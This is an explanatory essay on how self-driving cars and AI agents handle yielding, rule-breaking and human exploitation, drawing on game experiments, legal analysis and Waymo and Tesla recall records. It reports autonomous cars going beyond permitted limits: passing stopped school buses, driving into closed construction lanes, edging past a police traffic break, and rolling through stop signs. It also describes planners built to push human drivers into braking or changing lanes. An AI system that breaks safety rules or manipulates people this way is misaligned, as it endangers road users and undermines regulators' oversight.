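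θ = arctan(r_other / r_self)

The quantity r_self grows with the player's own average and current speed, and r_other grows with the other player's average speed. An angle near 0° means the player is pushing ahead, and an angle near 90° means the player is letting the other through. In good rounds, the two players' angles soon added up to about 90°. A lower sum meant both were racing for the crossing, and a higher sum meant both were hanging back. The measure is crude, because a pedestrian who slows down to look at a phone would count as generous.

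**The players recognised who had the advantage.** The player who started closer or faster usually went first. When they started equal, the vehicle still went first more often than the pedestrian, which the researchers attributed to its smaller penalty for a collision. Based on these results, they advised the models to speed up at the start if they had a clear lead, and later in the round to be more assertive as the vehicle and more cautious as the pedestrian.

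With all three principles and running values for the entropy and the angles in the prompt, all five models did better. DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama brought the risk of collision below the human level and still went first about as often as people. GPT remained timid, but less so than under the other prompts.

The language models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained small networks to copy DeepSeek's decisions under each prompt. Twenty-four new participants played 18 rounds with each network. Pairs of a person and the network that used the three principles scored nearly four times as much as pairs with the basic-prompt network, and 43% more than pairs of people. The people paired with the three-principles network averaged 68 points. The reported percentages imply that the network averaged about 52, and a player in a human pair about 42, so most of the improvement over human pairs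 went to the people.

The network that copied the collision-averse prompt came closest to always giving way, though it sometimes didn't. It outscored human pairs by about 28%, and the network with the three principles beat its combined score by only 12%. Avoiding collisions brings most of the benefit because a pair loses 250 points for a single collision.

Caution can fail when two cautious agents meet. When the researchers paired each network with a copy of itself, those without the principle about advantage scored poorly. Two identical agents need some difference between their situations to decide which should go. Networks trained to imitate people scored lower than those with the principles. One trained on only the best human rounds did worse than those also trained on weaker rounds, apparently because it never learned to recover from a bad start.

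A keyboard game leaves out most of what happens on a street. Players cannot steer, make eye contact or wave, no traffic builds up behind them, and the vehicle never exceeds 6 metres per second (about 22 kilometres an hour). They lose only points in a collision. The principle about advantage also looks worse outside the game. Under it, whoever has less to lose goes first, so the vehicle presses on and the pedestrian holds back. A real car that followed it would treat a pedestrian's fragility as a reason to go first, even where the pedestrian has the right of way. People may well behave like this, but the habit benefits drivers at pedestrians' expense.

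The live test was also artificial because all the participants believed that, as in the earlier experiment, they were usually playing with other people. They therefore had no reason to test whether their partner would give way, as a pedestrian might by stepping in front of a car known to be cautious.

### Once people know that the car will stop

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Adam Millard-Ball (2018) analysed that situation as a game of chicken. In the classic version, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. At a crosswalk, a pedestrian weighs the time saved by crossing now against the chance that the driver is drunk, distracted or malicious and will not stop.

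Suppose being hit is 100,000 times as bad for the pedestrian as crossing now is good. Stepping out is then worthwhile only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below about 1 in 100,000. So the pedestrian should wait if one human driver in 10,000 would fail to stop, but step out if only one self-driving car in a million would. A car that stops more reliably is therefore more likely to have to give way.

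Millard-Ball predicted that pedestrians would cross at will and that self-driving cars would be slow in dense city centres. He compared the passenger's experience to "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children", according to UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*. Cars might also cut in front of one another, each relying on the other to brake.

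This result comes from a model, not measurements, and it depends on two assumptions. As The Drive's *pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports, pedestrians must be able to tell which cars drive themselves, which is difficult while most cars have human drivers. The cars must also keep giving way, but Waymo has already made its cars more assertive. Not every pedestrian who steps out is exploiting the car, either. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, points out that pedestrians today give way to cars even where they have the right of way. At a crosswalk, a cautious car may just be letting them use a right that human drivers ignore.

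In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested what people do when a self-driving car has the right of way. In their online game, a person and the car approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and whoever starts closer is entitled to cross first. Participants earned 13 cents a round, minus 1 cent for every two seconds they took. In the control group, the car followed the rule but reversed off the bridge if the person drove onto it anyway.

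Of the 18 people in this group, 16 took the car's turn more than once in 20 rounds, and the other two never did. They knew they were driving unfairly, since only 32% of the group described their own driving as fair, while 91% said the car had driven fairly. One wrote, "Since the other car was completely submissive, I just did whatever was in my ...". The incentive is the one Millard-Ball described, but the rate on a real road may be much lower, because the stakes here were a few cents and nobody could get hurt.

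### Do people treat machines worse than other people?

Drivers also push in front of other drivers, so the bridge game alone does not show that machines fare worse than people. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) compared how people treat machines and other people in nine experiments with small sums of money. The researchers told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI agent, and the agent cooperated as often as people had in the same role.

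The clearest result comes from a game of trust. The first player can either end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player to choose the outcome. The second player can then cooperate, which gives each player 70, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Of the second players, 75% cooperated when a human had trusted them, compared with 34% when an AI agent had.

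Second players treated AI agents worse than human partners, but distrust does not explain the gap. Before learning what the first player had done, 79% of second players expected a human partner to trust them, and 83% expected an AI agent to do so.

The researchers also used a version of chicken, in which a player gets 100 by defecting against a partner who cooperates, but both get nothing if both defect. In this game, 69% of people cooperated with a person and 56% with an AI agent. Among those who expected their partner to cooperate, the figures were 73% and 57%. More people cooperated with the agent in a later replication that described it differently, so this gap is less certain than the one in the trust game. In another game, where defecting against a cooperative partner gained players nothing, people cooperated with machines about as often as with people. People were taking advantage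 of the machine for profit and did not seem to care about beating it.

Guilt may be part of the reason. In the ninth experiment, players who exploited a partner's kindness felt much less guilty if the partner was an AI agent. In most of these games, though, the agent's points were worth nothing to anyone. In one replication, the points became money for the institution the agent represented, and people still exploited the agent in the trust game. Seeing the passenger in a self-driving taxi might change how another driver behaves, but these experiments did not test that.

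The participants in that research lived in the United States. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at the same time, and each gains by defecting, whatever the other does. The table gives the share of people who cooperated.

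| | With a person | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game (second player), United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust game (second player), Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

Japanese participants who had exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans. The Japanese participants felt about as bad as when they had exploited a person. The study cannot show whether guilt kept other participants from exploiting the agent, or why the two countries differ.

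The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one it observed in Japan, so people there may still exploit machines. The evidence that Americans exploit machines more than Japanese people do is stronger, but it comes from the trust game, and the prisoner's dilemma results are inconclusive. Karpus and colleagues nevertheless suggest that if behaviour on the road follows the same pattern, driverless taxis will catch on in Tokyo before New York. A yielding policy that works in one city may then fail in another with the same traffic rules.

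### Is exploitation a fair price for safety?

One reply is that it hardly matters if people make an agent wait. A car might lose ten seconds to a pushy pedestrian, and as far as anyone knows it doesn't suffer from the delay, but hitting the pedestrian would do harm that nobody can undo.

This argument is right that an agent should brake whenever a collision threatens, whoever is in the wrong. But an agent can do that without giving up its turn to everyone who might want it. At the one-lane bridge, stopping would also have prevented a crash, so when the agent reversed as soon as the other driver moved, it was choosing who should go first.

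Giving way also delays other people. Suppose a pedestrian steps out, saving ten seconds and delaying a car by five. If the car is alone, this saves time overall. If six cars are queued behind it, the drivers lose 35 seconds between them. The philosopher Ophelia Deroy, who co-wrote both studies by Karpus and colleagues, makes the same point about merging in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*. Refusing to let a self-driving car in seems like a small selfish act, but if nobody lets such cars in, "they will create their own traffic jams on the side".

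Slower cars can benefit some people. Millard-Ball thought they might lead people to walk and cycle more, and that cities could respond by designing streets for pedestrians. But cities could also fence off the pavement and punish jaywalking to keep traffic moving, which would leave pedestrians worse off than before the cautious cars arrived.

Constant yielding may even make people somewhat less safe. People who get used to stepping in front of cars that always stop may do the same to a human driver who doesn't. That risk is plausible, but none of these experiments measured it. The direct evidence on how much an agent loses by being cautious is mixed. The cautious network did nearly as well as the best one in the keyboard game, where people did not know they were playing a machine, but almost everyone took advantage of the agent's caution at the bridge, where they did know.

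### A car that punishes

Cooper and colleagues gave a second group of participants a car that retaliated. Game theorists have long known that the threat of later punishment can sustain cooperation when the same players meet repeatedly. The question is how harsh the punishment should be. Ramming the other car would deter its driver but would be unacceptable, and blocking the bridge forever would hurt the retaliating car's own passenger too.

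Their answer adapts the leader-follower game. The car commits to a policy π_A, and M(π_A) is the person's best response to it. V_A and V_B are the payoffs that the car and the person can then expect. The car chooses π_A to

maximise V_A(π_A, M(π_A)), subject to V_B(π_A, M(π_A)) ≤ θ

Under this formula, the car maximizes its own payoff while keeping the person's payoff at or below a cap, θ. The paper calls this a Stackelberg punishment. Without the cap, the formula gives the ordinary solution to a leader-follower game. Here, that means the car always goes first, regardless of who is closer.

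To find the policy, the researchers reduced the bridge to four positions for each car and listed the possible sequences of moves as a tree with about 2.6 million points. The algorithm works backwards from the ends of the branches. At each point, it records which pairs of payoffs the car can bring about, assuming the person will choose whatever is best for them. When it reaches the start, it picks the pair that is best for the car among those that keep the person within the cap.

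The car yields if the cap is 12 cents or more. Between 10 and 12 cents, it goes first and crosses the bridge quickly. Below 10 cents, it also goes first but lingers on the bridge, and the lower the cap, the longer it lingers. The researchers set the cap at 2 cents, so the car blocks the bridge for 18 seconds before it finishes crossing.

The car used this policy only in the round after a person took the car's turn. If the person behaved in that round, the car went back to cooperating. The car sounded its horn while someone was taking its turn and throughout each punishment round, because without the horn people had not understood what it was reacting to.

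Of the 31 people in this group who took the car's turn at least once, 17 did so again, compared with all 16 who took it in the control group. One participant said a single punishment was enough, because "the car went agonizingly slow". In this group, 73% described their own driving as fair, more than twice the share in the control group. The punishment did not cause much resentment, since 85% still thought the car had driven fairly.

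### The case against punishment by machines

People already enforce road norms with horns and angry looks, and Karpus and colleagues suggest that cooperation with machines suffers partly because a self-driving car cannot give anyone an angry look. On this view, a car that punishes only restores the pressure human drivers have always faced. But a glare does the offender almost no harm, whereas this car deliberately holds someone up for 18 seconds on a public road. Nobody has given its manufacturer the authority to do that, and drivers stuck behind the offender would be delayed just as long despite having done nothing wrong.

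The car also punishes mistakes. Suppose a driver who always means to respect the order misjudges which car is closer in one round out of 20. The car would retaliate after each error, although the driver needed no deterrent. A more forgiving car could wait for a second offence before retaliating, but then any driver could ignore the order once without being punished.

The method also requires the same person and car to meet repeatedly. In the experiment, each person faced the same car 20 times in a row. On a real road, a driver who cuts in front of a taxi may never see it again. A company could get around this by having its whole fleet recognise and remember offenders, but that would mean tracking people across a city to punish them for inconsiderate behaviour.

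It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the punishment, because the experiment compared a car that gave way completely with one that both honked and retaliated. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of the horn from that of the delay, although participants' comments point mainly to the delay. The experiment did not include a car that held its ground without honking or retaliating.

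Such a car would set off promptly when it had the right of way. If the person drove onto the bridge anyway, it would stop and sound its horn, but it would not reverse. This too would delay the person, but they could end the delay at any time by backing off, and the car would not have to remember who they were. It would still have to give way in some cases, for example if the other driver could not reverse or had an ambulance behind them. The designer could make the car weigh other people's inconvenience in its planning, so that it would refuse to give way only when that inconvenience was small.

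## What should an agent do when common practice breaks the rules?

At the one-lane bridge, a car that held its ground was also following the rule. But often most of the drivers around an agent are speeding, rolling through stop signs or crossing a double line to get past a parked van. The agent then has to choose between following the written rule and doing what the other drivers do.

### Are traffic rules limits or costs?

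Some engineers argue that self-driving cars should treat traffic rules as people do. Few drivers on a US highway expect a ticket for going a few miles an hour over the limit. When a double-parked car blocks the lane, drivers cross the double yellow line instead of waiting for it to move. In effect, they weigh the likely fine and the danger of breaking a rule against the time they would save.

Planning software can handle a rule in either way. It usually looks for the path with the lowest total cost, counting things such as delay and hard braking. A designer can make a rule a constraint, which excludes every path that breaks it, or add it to the costs. The engineers propose a constraint against collisions and costs for most traffic rules:

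minimise delay + w · (rules broken), subject to no collision

Here w is the penalty for breaking a rule, in seconds of delay. Suppose a van will block the lane for 120 seconds, and the car could get round it in 5 seconds by crossing the line. If w is 50, the total is 120 for waiting and 55 for passing, so the car passes as soon as the other lane is clear. If the rule against crossing the line is instead a constraint that the car cannot break, the car stops behind the van and becomes another obstacle to the traffic behind it.

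The problem is that someone has to choose w. If w is 3, the car would cross the line to save four seconds. A legislature made the rule, but the company would decide how much weight the car gives it, and its passengers would usually prefer a low weight.

Philosophers who study mixed traffic object that machines should not copy illegal or immoral habits. Their main example is speeding, which exposes other people to more risk than they have agreed to through their laws. The extra risk is considerable. Suppose two cars are side by side, one doing 30 miles an hour and the other 40, when a child runs out. Both start braking half a second later and slow by 7 metres per second every second. When the faster car reaches the place where the slower one stops, it is still doing about 29 miles an hour.

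This objection is strong against speeding but much weaker against slowly passing a van on an empty street. The engineers are also right that a car can cause trouble by driving unlike everyone else. Most crashes involving self-driving cars in 2015 were minor collisions in which an ordinary car ran into the back of a slow-moving automated one.

### Three ways to make drivers and machines compatible

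The philosophers describe three ways to reduce such clashes, and complain that the debate has concentrated on the first.

The first is to make machines drive more like people. They accept this where the human habit is legal and harmless. Creeping forward to claim a turn after a full stop would probably qualify, but speeding would not.

The second is to keep people involved, because a car need not handle every situation by itself. This is fair only if an ordinary person can do what the car asks. It is unreasonable to expect a passenger to take over a second before a crash, but a person could decide whether a stationary car may cross a line. Driverless taxis already have remote staff. Bindley reports that when police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, an operator apologised through the car's speaker. California now requires companies to respond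 to calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

The third is to make human driving more like machine driving, for example with speed limiters, collision warnings or locks that stop a drunk driver from starting the car. These would help only once a great many drivers had them, so they don't settle what an agent should do in today's traffic.

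### When obeying a rule would cause a crash

There is little dispute about a car that has to break a rule to avoid hitting someone. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, set four conditions for doing so:

- breaking the rule is necessary to avoid an imminent collision or reduce its harm;
- the car cannot avoid the collision while obeying the rules;
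- the car predicts that obeying would cause greater harm;
- breaking the rule does not breach the car's duty of care to another road user.

A car may therefore exceed the speed limit to avoid an oncoming vehicle if braking would not prevent the crash. Under the last condition, it must not swerve into a cyclist to save two pedestrians.

The conditions are modelled on the necessity defence in US law, in which defendants admit breaking the law but argue that they had no reasonable alternative and prevented a greater harm. Courts have often been sensible about such cases. In a California case about a reckless drive to hospital, the judge wrote that nobody should have to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". A Texas court held that leaving a lane to avoid a fallen branch or a stray cyclist is not an offence if it is prudent.

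The same reasoning does not clearly justify speeding when everyone else speeds. Matching fast traffic may slightly lower the risk, but it does not avoid an imminent collision, and a car can usually keep to the limit in the slow lane. Google once programmed its test cars to exceed the limit where it judged this safer. D'Amato and colleagues find no clear legal defence for routine speeding, even though one of them had earlier argued for weighing traffic rules against other goals.

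### When somebody else breaks the rule

Sometimes the agent obeys the rules and another driver does not. Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, has proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which should prevent all collisions if every road user follows them. Under these rules, a car with priority may go when others let it, but it may not use its priority to force its way through. When another driver fails to give way, the car must avoid the collision if it can do so without causing another one.

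To apply this principle, the agent has to tell whether the other driver is giving way. A car moving at speed v, at a distance d from its stop line, can stop in time only if it slows at a rate of at least

v² / (2d)

Suppose the other car is doing 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour). If it is 45 metres from the line, it would have to slow by 2.5 metres per second every second to stop there, which is ordinary braking. At 20 metres it would have to slow by 5.6, which is hard braking. At 10 metres it would need 11.3, more than ordinary tyres allow, so the car will cross the line and the agent must give up its turn.

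The difficult cases are in the middle, where the other driver may be ignoring the sign or just braking late. If the threshold is too low, the agent will overreact to late brakers, as Google's car did on its 2015 test ride. If it is too high, the agent may no longer have room to stop.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety also defines how far to stay behind another car. The minimum distance is

vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

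Here v is the speed of the car behind and u that of the car in front. The car behind takes time ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The car in front may brake as hard as B. If both are travelling at 15 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds and a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the gap has to be at least about 26 metres.

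D'Amato and colleagues point out that this distance is considerably longer than the law's duty of care requires, because it is meant to guarantee that the cars never collide. In a busy city, other drivers will often cut into a 26-metre gap, and the agent then has to drop back and open another. The rule prevents collisions but lets pushy drivers gain a place, as they did with the submissive car at the bridge. That seems acceptable when the alternative is a crash, but designers have a reason to keep the margin no larger than it needs to be.

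### When a rule holds up traffic

The parked van is a different problem, because a car that obeys the rule delays people but endangers nobody. Chris Ludwick, the Waymo manager who explained the company's "confidently assertive" style to Bindley, argued that the rules can conflict, since a driver should not cross a double yellow line but also should not obstruct traffic. A person stuck behind a stopped delivery truck would go around it, and Waymo's cars now do the same.

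D'Amato and colleagues reach much the same conclusion on narrower grounds. They say that if the traffic code lets drivers cross the line to avoid an obstruction, a car may count a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction and pass it when reasonably safe. If the code is explicit and has no such exception, they want the company to raise the matter with the regulator and obey the rule in the meantime. They add that a legislature can change how cars that follow the code behave by changing the code, whereas human drivers may ignore the new rule.

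The size of a fleet strengthens their case. A driver who decides that a rule is silly affects one car, but the same decision in Waymo's software affects more than 4,000. However, a regulator may take years to correct a bad rule, and until then people are stuck behind parked vans.

Rolling stops are harder to defend. In early 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars in the United States because a test version of its driver-assistance software was designed to roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. It did so only at all-way stops where it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Visibility also had to be good, and every road at the crossing had to have a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less. Tesla told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, that it knew of no crashes caused by the feature, but agreed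 to disable it.

Tesla had copied common practice quite accurately, judging by Feest's observations in Berkeley. But the best argument for copying an illegal habit is that other people rely on it, and at an empty crossing hardly anyone does, except a driver behind who expects the car to roll. One San Francisco resident told Bindley that she doesn't want to be stuck behind a Waymo making a full stop on a quiet street, though she also doesn't entirely trust the cars to judge when rolling is safe. A full stop delays her by a few seconds, whereas rolling safely would require the software to be right every time it concluded that nobody was there.

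Bindley also mentions a second-hand report of a Waymo rolling through a stop, although the company says its cars are designed to stop fully. Another Waymo changed lanes without signalling. Ludwick would not discuss particular incidents, so it is unclear which were policy and which were errors. His argument about obstructing traffic applies to the delivery truck, but not to a missing signal or a U-turn in front of a sign that forbids it.

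Weighing rules against traffic flow can also go badly wrong. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. In late 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for such buses and then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed this to a software feature meant to keep its cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After a change in how the software predicted what others would do, it sometimes wrongly classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

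Waymo knew of 12 school-bus citations and no collisions, and updated all 3,067 affected cars in November 2025. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations had come after it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Keeping out of a bus's way is normally considerate, but the school-bus rule exists to make cars wait. Setting the same penalty for breaking every traffic rule would miss this difference, so an agent should treat the school-bus rule as a constraint.

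### When an officer overrides the rule

A police officer can wave cars through a red light or hold them at a green one. An agent then has to set the ordinary rule aside, often in response to a gesture.

California's highway patrol uses a manoeuvre called a traffic break to clear debris or protect a crash scene. Patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes a Waymo that came up to a traffic break on Interstate 280 on November 6, 2026, and edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars. Rivers adds that it went briefly onto the shoulder before officers moved their cars to block it. The Waymo then returned to the queue.

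In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him too. He had never heard of the practice, but he slowed down and stayed back because police with their lights on were swerving in front of him. On most freeways an opening is just room to pass. Hogan inferred what this one meant from what the officers were evidently trying to do, and a list of rules does not provide that kind of inference.

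Hand signals cause similar trouble. One of Waymo's two recalls that month followed a collision at a crossing where an officer was directing traffic. According to Claims Journal, the car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software by November 6. A sensible default would be to treat an officer's order to stop as still in force when the officer is out of view, until clear evidence shows that it has ended.

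Hogan also asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer. Stopping for an impostor loses some time, but driving through a red light for one could kill someone. So the car can obey almost anyone who signals it to stop, but it should need much better evidence before it follows a signal to go, and should call a remote operator if it is unsure.

Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to follow the cones and signs that road crews use to direct traffic. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo listed six occasions in April 2026 when its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the zones, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards,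 or both. The company stopped or restricted freeway driving, changed the software and resumed in late June.

The problem came back. Rivers reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11. Waymo then suspended freeway rides elsewhere too, and by the end of November it had no other remedy for the fault.

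Officials in California can also give orders to a whole fleet electronically. Emergency services can close an area to driverless cars, and those already inside must leave, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. California Insider adds that companies have two minutes to direct their cars out. With these orders, the cars don't have to interpret gestures at a large fire. The orders are less useful on a freeway where officers set up a traffic break on the spot, so cars still have to understand the signals people give. The highway patrol had no contact with Waymo over the incident on Interstate 280.

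### Do low crash rates excuse the violations?

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. The company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have. Waymo also says that nobody was hurt and no car hit anything in the recent closed-lane incidents.

These figures are a good reason not to overreact. If a ban moves passengers into cars with human drivers, it may cause more injuries than it prevents. The figures also show no sign that assertive driving has made the cars more dangerous. In December 2025 the company reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and the more recent figure is better. But the fleet and the cities it serves changed over the same period, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of driving style.

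But an average over all driving comes mostly from miles with no cones, police officers or school buses, so it is weak evidence of the risk to a worker in a closed lane, who expects no traffic there. The small number of incidents doesn't establish that risk either. If each of the 11 closed-lane incidents had independently carried a 20% chance of a collision, there would still have been about a 9% chance of no collisions.

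The overall safety record is therefore a good reason to keep the cars on city streets while Waymo works on the fault. Waymo should still fix it, because a car that stays out of construction zones and waits for school buses would keep nearly all of its safety advantage.

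## When does predicting people turn into taking advantage of them?

A self-driving car can obey every traffic rule, hit nobody and still take advantage of other people. If its software predicts that a driver will brake to avoid a crash, the car can pull in front and make them brake. Human drivers do this too, and traffic would barely move if drivers never relied on each other to make room. Whether the car is taking advantage of someone therefore depends on how it uses its predictions.

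### Planning with the response in mind

Planning software traditionally predicts where other cars will go and then keeps out of their way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, pointed out that this ignores how other drivers respond to the car. Their planner treats the car as the leader in a leader-follower game:

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

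u_H*(x, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

Here x describes where both cars are and how they are moving. The car's plan u_R is a short sequence of steering and acceleration commands, and u_H is the corresponding sequence for the person. R_R and R_H are the total rewards that the car and the person get over that period, and u_H* is the person's best response to the car's plan. The car carries out only the first step of its plan and then plans again.

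When the car changes its plan slightly, its reward changes for two reasons:

∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H) · (∂u_H*/∂u_R)

The first term is the direct effect, such as being further down the road. The second is what the car gains because the person does something different. A traditional planner treats the second term as zero. In a lane-change example from Sadigh and colleagues' poster, a car that treats the driver as a moving obstacle merges behind them, while a car that anticipates that the driver will brake merges ahead.

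To estimate R_H, the researchers recorded one person driving in a simulator and worked out how much weight that driver gave to speed, staying in lane and avoiding collisions. They then tested the planner on ten other drivers, who used a steering wheel and pedals. In each situation, they gave the car an extra reward for affecting the driver in a particular way. The car pulled in front of drivers to slow them down, and straddled two lanes to push them into a third. At a crossing it backed up slightly, and many more drivers then went first. Drivers reacted in the intended direction, though not exactly as predicted.

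The same equations produced both backing up, which gives the other driver time, and pulling in front, which takes time away. Only the car's reward differed. In simulation, the car also merged ahead of people when its only goal was to arrive sooner, so a designer can produce a pushy car without meaning to.

### How the prediction goes wrong

Real drivers don't always choose their best response. The usual way to allow for this is the noisy-rational model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

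P(u_H | x, u_R) = exp(R_H(x, u_R, u_H)) / Σ exp(R_H(x, u_R, u)), summed over every action u open to the person

Suppose a car cuts in and the driver behind can brake or carry on. If braking is worth 2 more to the driver than carrying on, the model gives a 12% chance that they won't brake. If it is worth 10 more, that chance falls to about 1 in 22,000.

Under the model, serious mistakes are therefore extremely rare. That is reasonable for a driver who has seen the danger, but not for one who is looking at a phone. Suppose cutting in saves the car 4 seconds and a collision is as bad as losing 10,000 seconds. At the model's collision probability of 1 in 22,000, the expected loss is about half a second, and cutting in looks worthwhile. If one driver in 100 is distracted and fails to brake, the expected loss is 100 seconds. Sadigh and colleagues used the noisy model to learn the driver's preferences,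 but their planner assumed the driver would always choose the best response.

The planner makes a different error when the car surprises someone, because it assumes that the person can tell what the car is about to do and responds from the start. Suppose the car is going 20 metres per second and merges 12 metres ahead of a driver going 25, who can comfortably slow by 3 metres per second every second. If the driver brakes at once, they get about 4 metres closer before the speeds match, which leaves nearly 8. If they react one second late, the gap shrinks to under 3 metres, and if they react two seconds late, they hit the car.

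A driver who is more cautious than the model predicts causes trouble too, because they may brake much harder than expected and force the driver behind them to brake hard as well. The 2016 planner models its effect on only one person, so it doesn't account for that second driver.

People also change their responses as they get to know a car. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) retested this kind of planner with a car that was rewarded more the slower the other person drove. Ten people drove in a simulator, and 45 others watched animations online and chose whether to yield or pass. Each met the car 36 times on highways, at intersections and at roundabouts. By the end, the online participants were passing the car more often and the drivers were getting further up the road. The drivers had practised without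 the car until they reached expert scores, so their gains were probably not just due to better driving.

Sagheb and colleagues treat the fading influence as a fault and offer a planner that also predicts how people's responses will change with experience. In a later study with 20 drivers, the planner kept its influence better than earlier methods did. This is worrying if a car uses its influence to slow people down without benefiting them, because their main defence against such a car is learning to ignore it.

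### Charging the car for the trouble it causes

The obvious remedy is to make the car count other people's losses. Suppose that merging ahead saves the car 4 seconds and costs a driver 3. If the car gives the driver's time a weight of w relative to its own, it should merge only when

4 − 3w > 0, which means w < 4/3

A car that counts both equally will merge, since the two together save a second, but a car with w = 2 will wait. Cosgun, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2018) built a similar weight, called a "selfishness factor", into a planner and tried six settings with 21 people on a simulated highway.

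Giving the car's time and other drivers' time equal weight can be unfair, because it lets the car delay every driver it meets by 3 seconds as long as it saves 4. If drivers merged ahead of the car equally often, everyone would save a net second per pair of merges. But if only the car merges ahead, it gets all the savings and the drivers only lose time.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, proposed charging the car only for the trouble it adds. The car minimises

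C_self + λ · max(0, C_H − C_alt)

C_self is the car's cost in delay, risk and discomfort. C_H is the person's cost under the car's plan, and C_alt is what that cost would have been in some baseline situation. The weight λ sets how courteous the car is. In simulated lane changes, a car with a higher λ left a larger gap when it merged ahead of another driver, and merged behind if that driver was going fast enough. When turning left, a selfish car went at once and made an oncoming driver brake, whereas a courteous one waited in the middle of the intersection.

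The baseline could be a world in which the car is absent, one in which it does everything it can to help the person, or one in which it carries on as before. In the lane change, all three give the same result, because the driver would have kept going undisturbed. They differ when a person wants to turn right into the path of a car coming from their left. Suppose the person loses 4 seconds if the car goes first, and the car loses 3 seconds if it gives way.

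| Baseline | Person's delay in the baseline | Charge to the car for going first | When the car gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car is absent | 0 | 4λ | if λ > 0.75 |
| Car helps as much as possible | 0 | 4λ | if λ > 0.75 |
| Car carries on as before | 4 | 0 | never |

Sun and colleagues' simulations showed the same pattern. The car went first under the last baseline and slowed down under the other two.

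The baseline cost in the formula affects the car's behavior only because the charge can't fall below zero. The baseline doesn't depend on what the car does next, so without that cut-off, subtracting it wouldn't change what the car does. When the baseline is the most helpful car possible, the person can never do better than the baseline, so the cut-off never applies. The car then behaves exactly as if it counted the person's whole cost, an approach that Sun and colleagues reject as possibly too conservative.

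Using the car's existing behavior as the baseline has the opposite weakness, because it is too lenient on a car that is already driving aggressively. If the car speeds up before reaching the crossing, the person would have had to wait anyway, so the delay doesn't count against the car. A better baseline would be what the person could expect from a car that followed the local convention. A driver turning right normally waits for traffic going straight, so that driver's wait wouldn't count against a car that goes straight through first. If the driver had the right of way, the full 4 seconds would count.

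People also seem to drive with some courtesy. Adding the courtesy term to a model of human driving brought its predictions significantly closer to the paths of real drivers in NGSIM, a collection of traffic recordings. But the term relies on the same human model as the rest of the plan. If a car with λ = 2 predicts that merging will delay another driver by 1 second, it will merge to save itself 4 seconds. If the actual delay is 3 seconds, the merge is discourteous, but the car does not detect this.

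### Testing drivers and steering them

Creeping forward can show a car whether a driver means to yield. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, use similar probes, such as edging towards another lane, to find out whether a driver is paying attention. If b stands for the probabilities that the car gives to each type of driver, its planner maximises

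r_R + μ · [H(b now) − H(b after the reaction)]

where r_R is the car's ordinary reward, H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier, and μ is the value of information. If the car starts out undecided between "attentive" and "distracted" and ends up 90% sure, its uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the probe earns 0.53μ.

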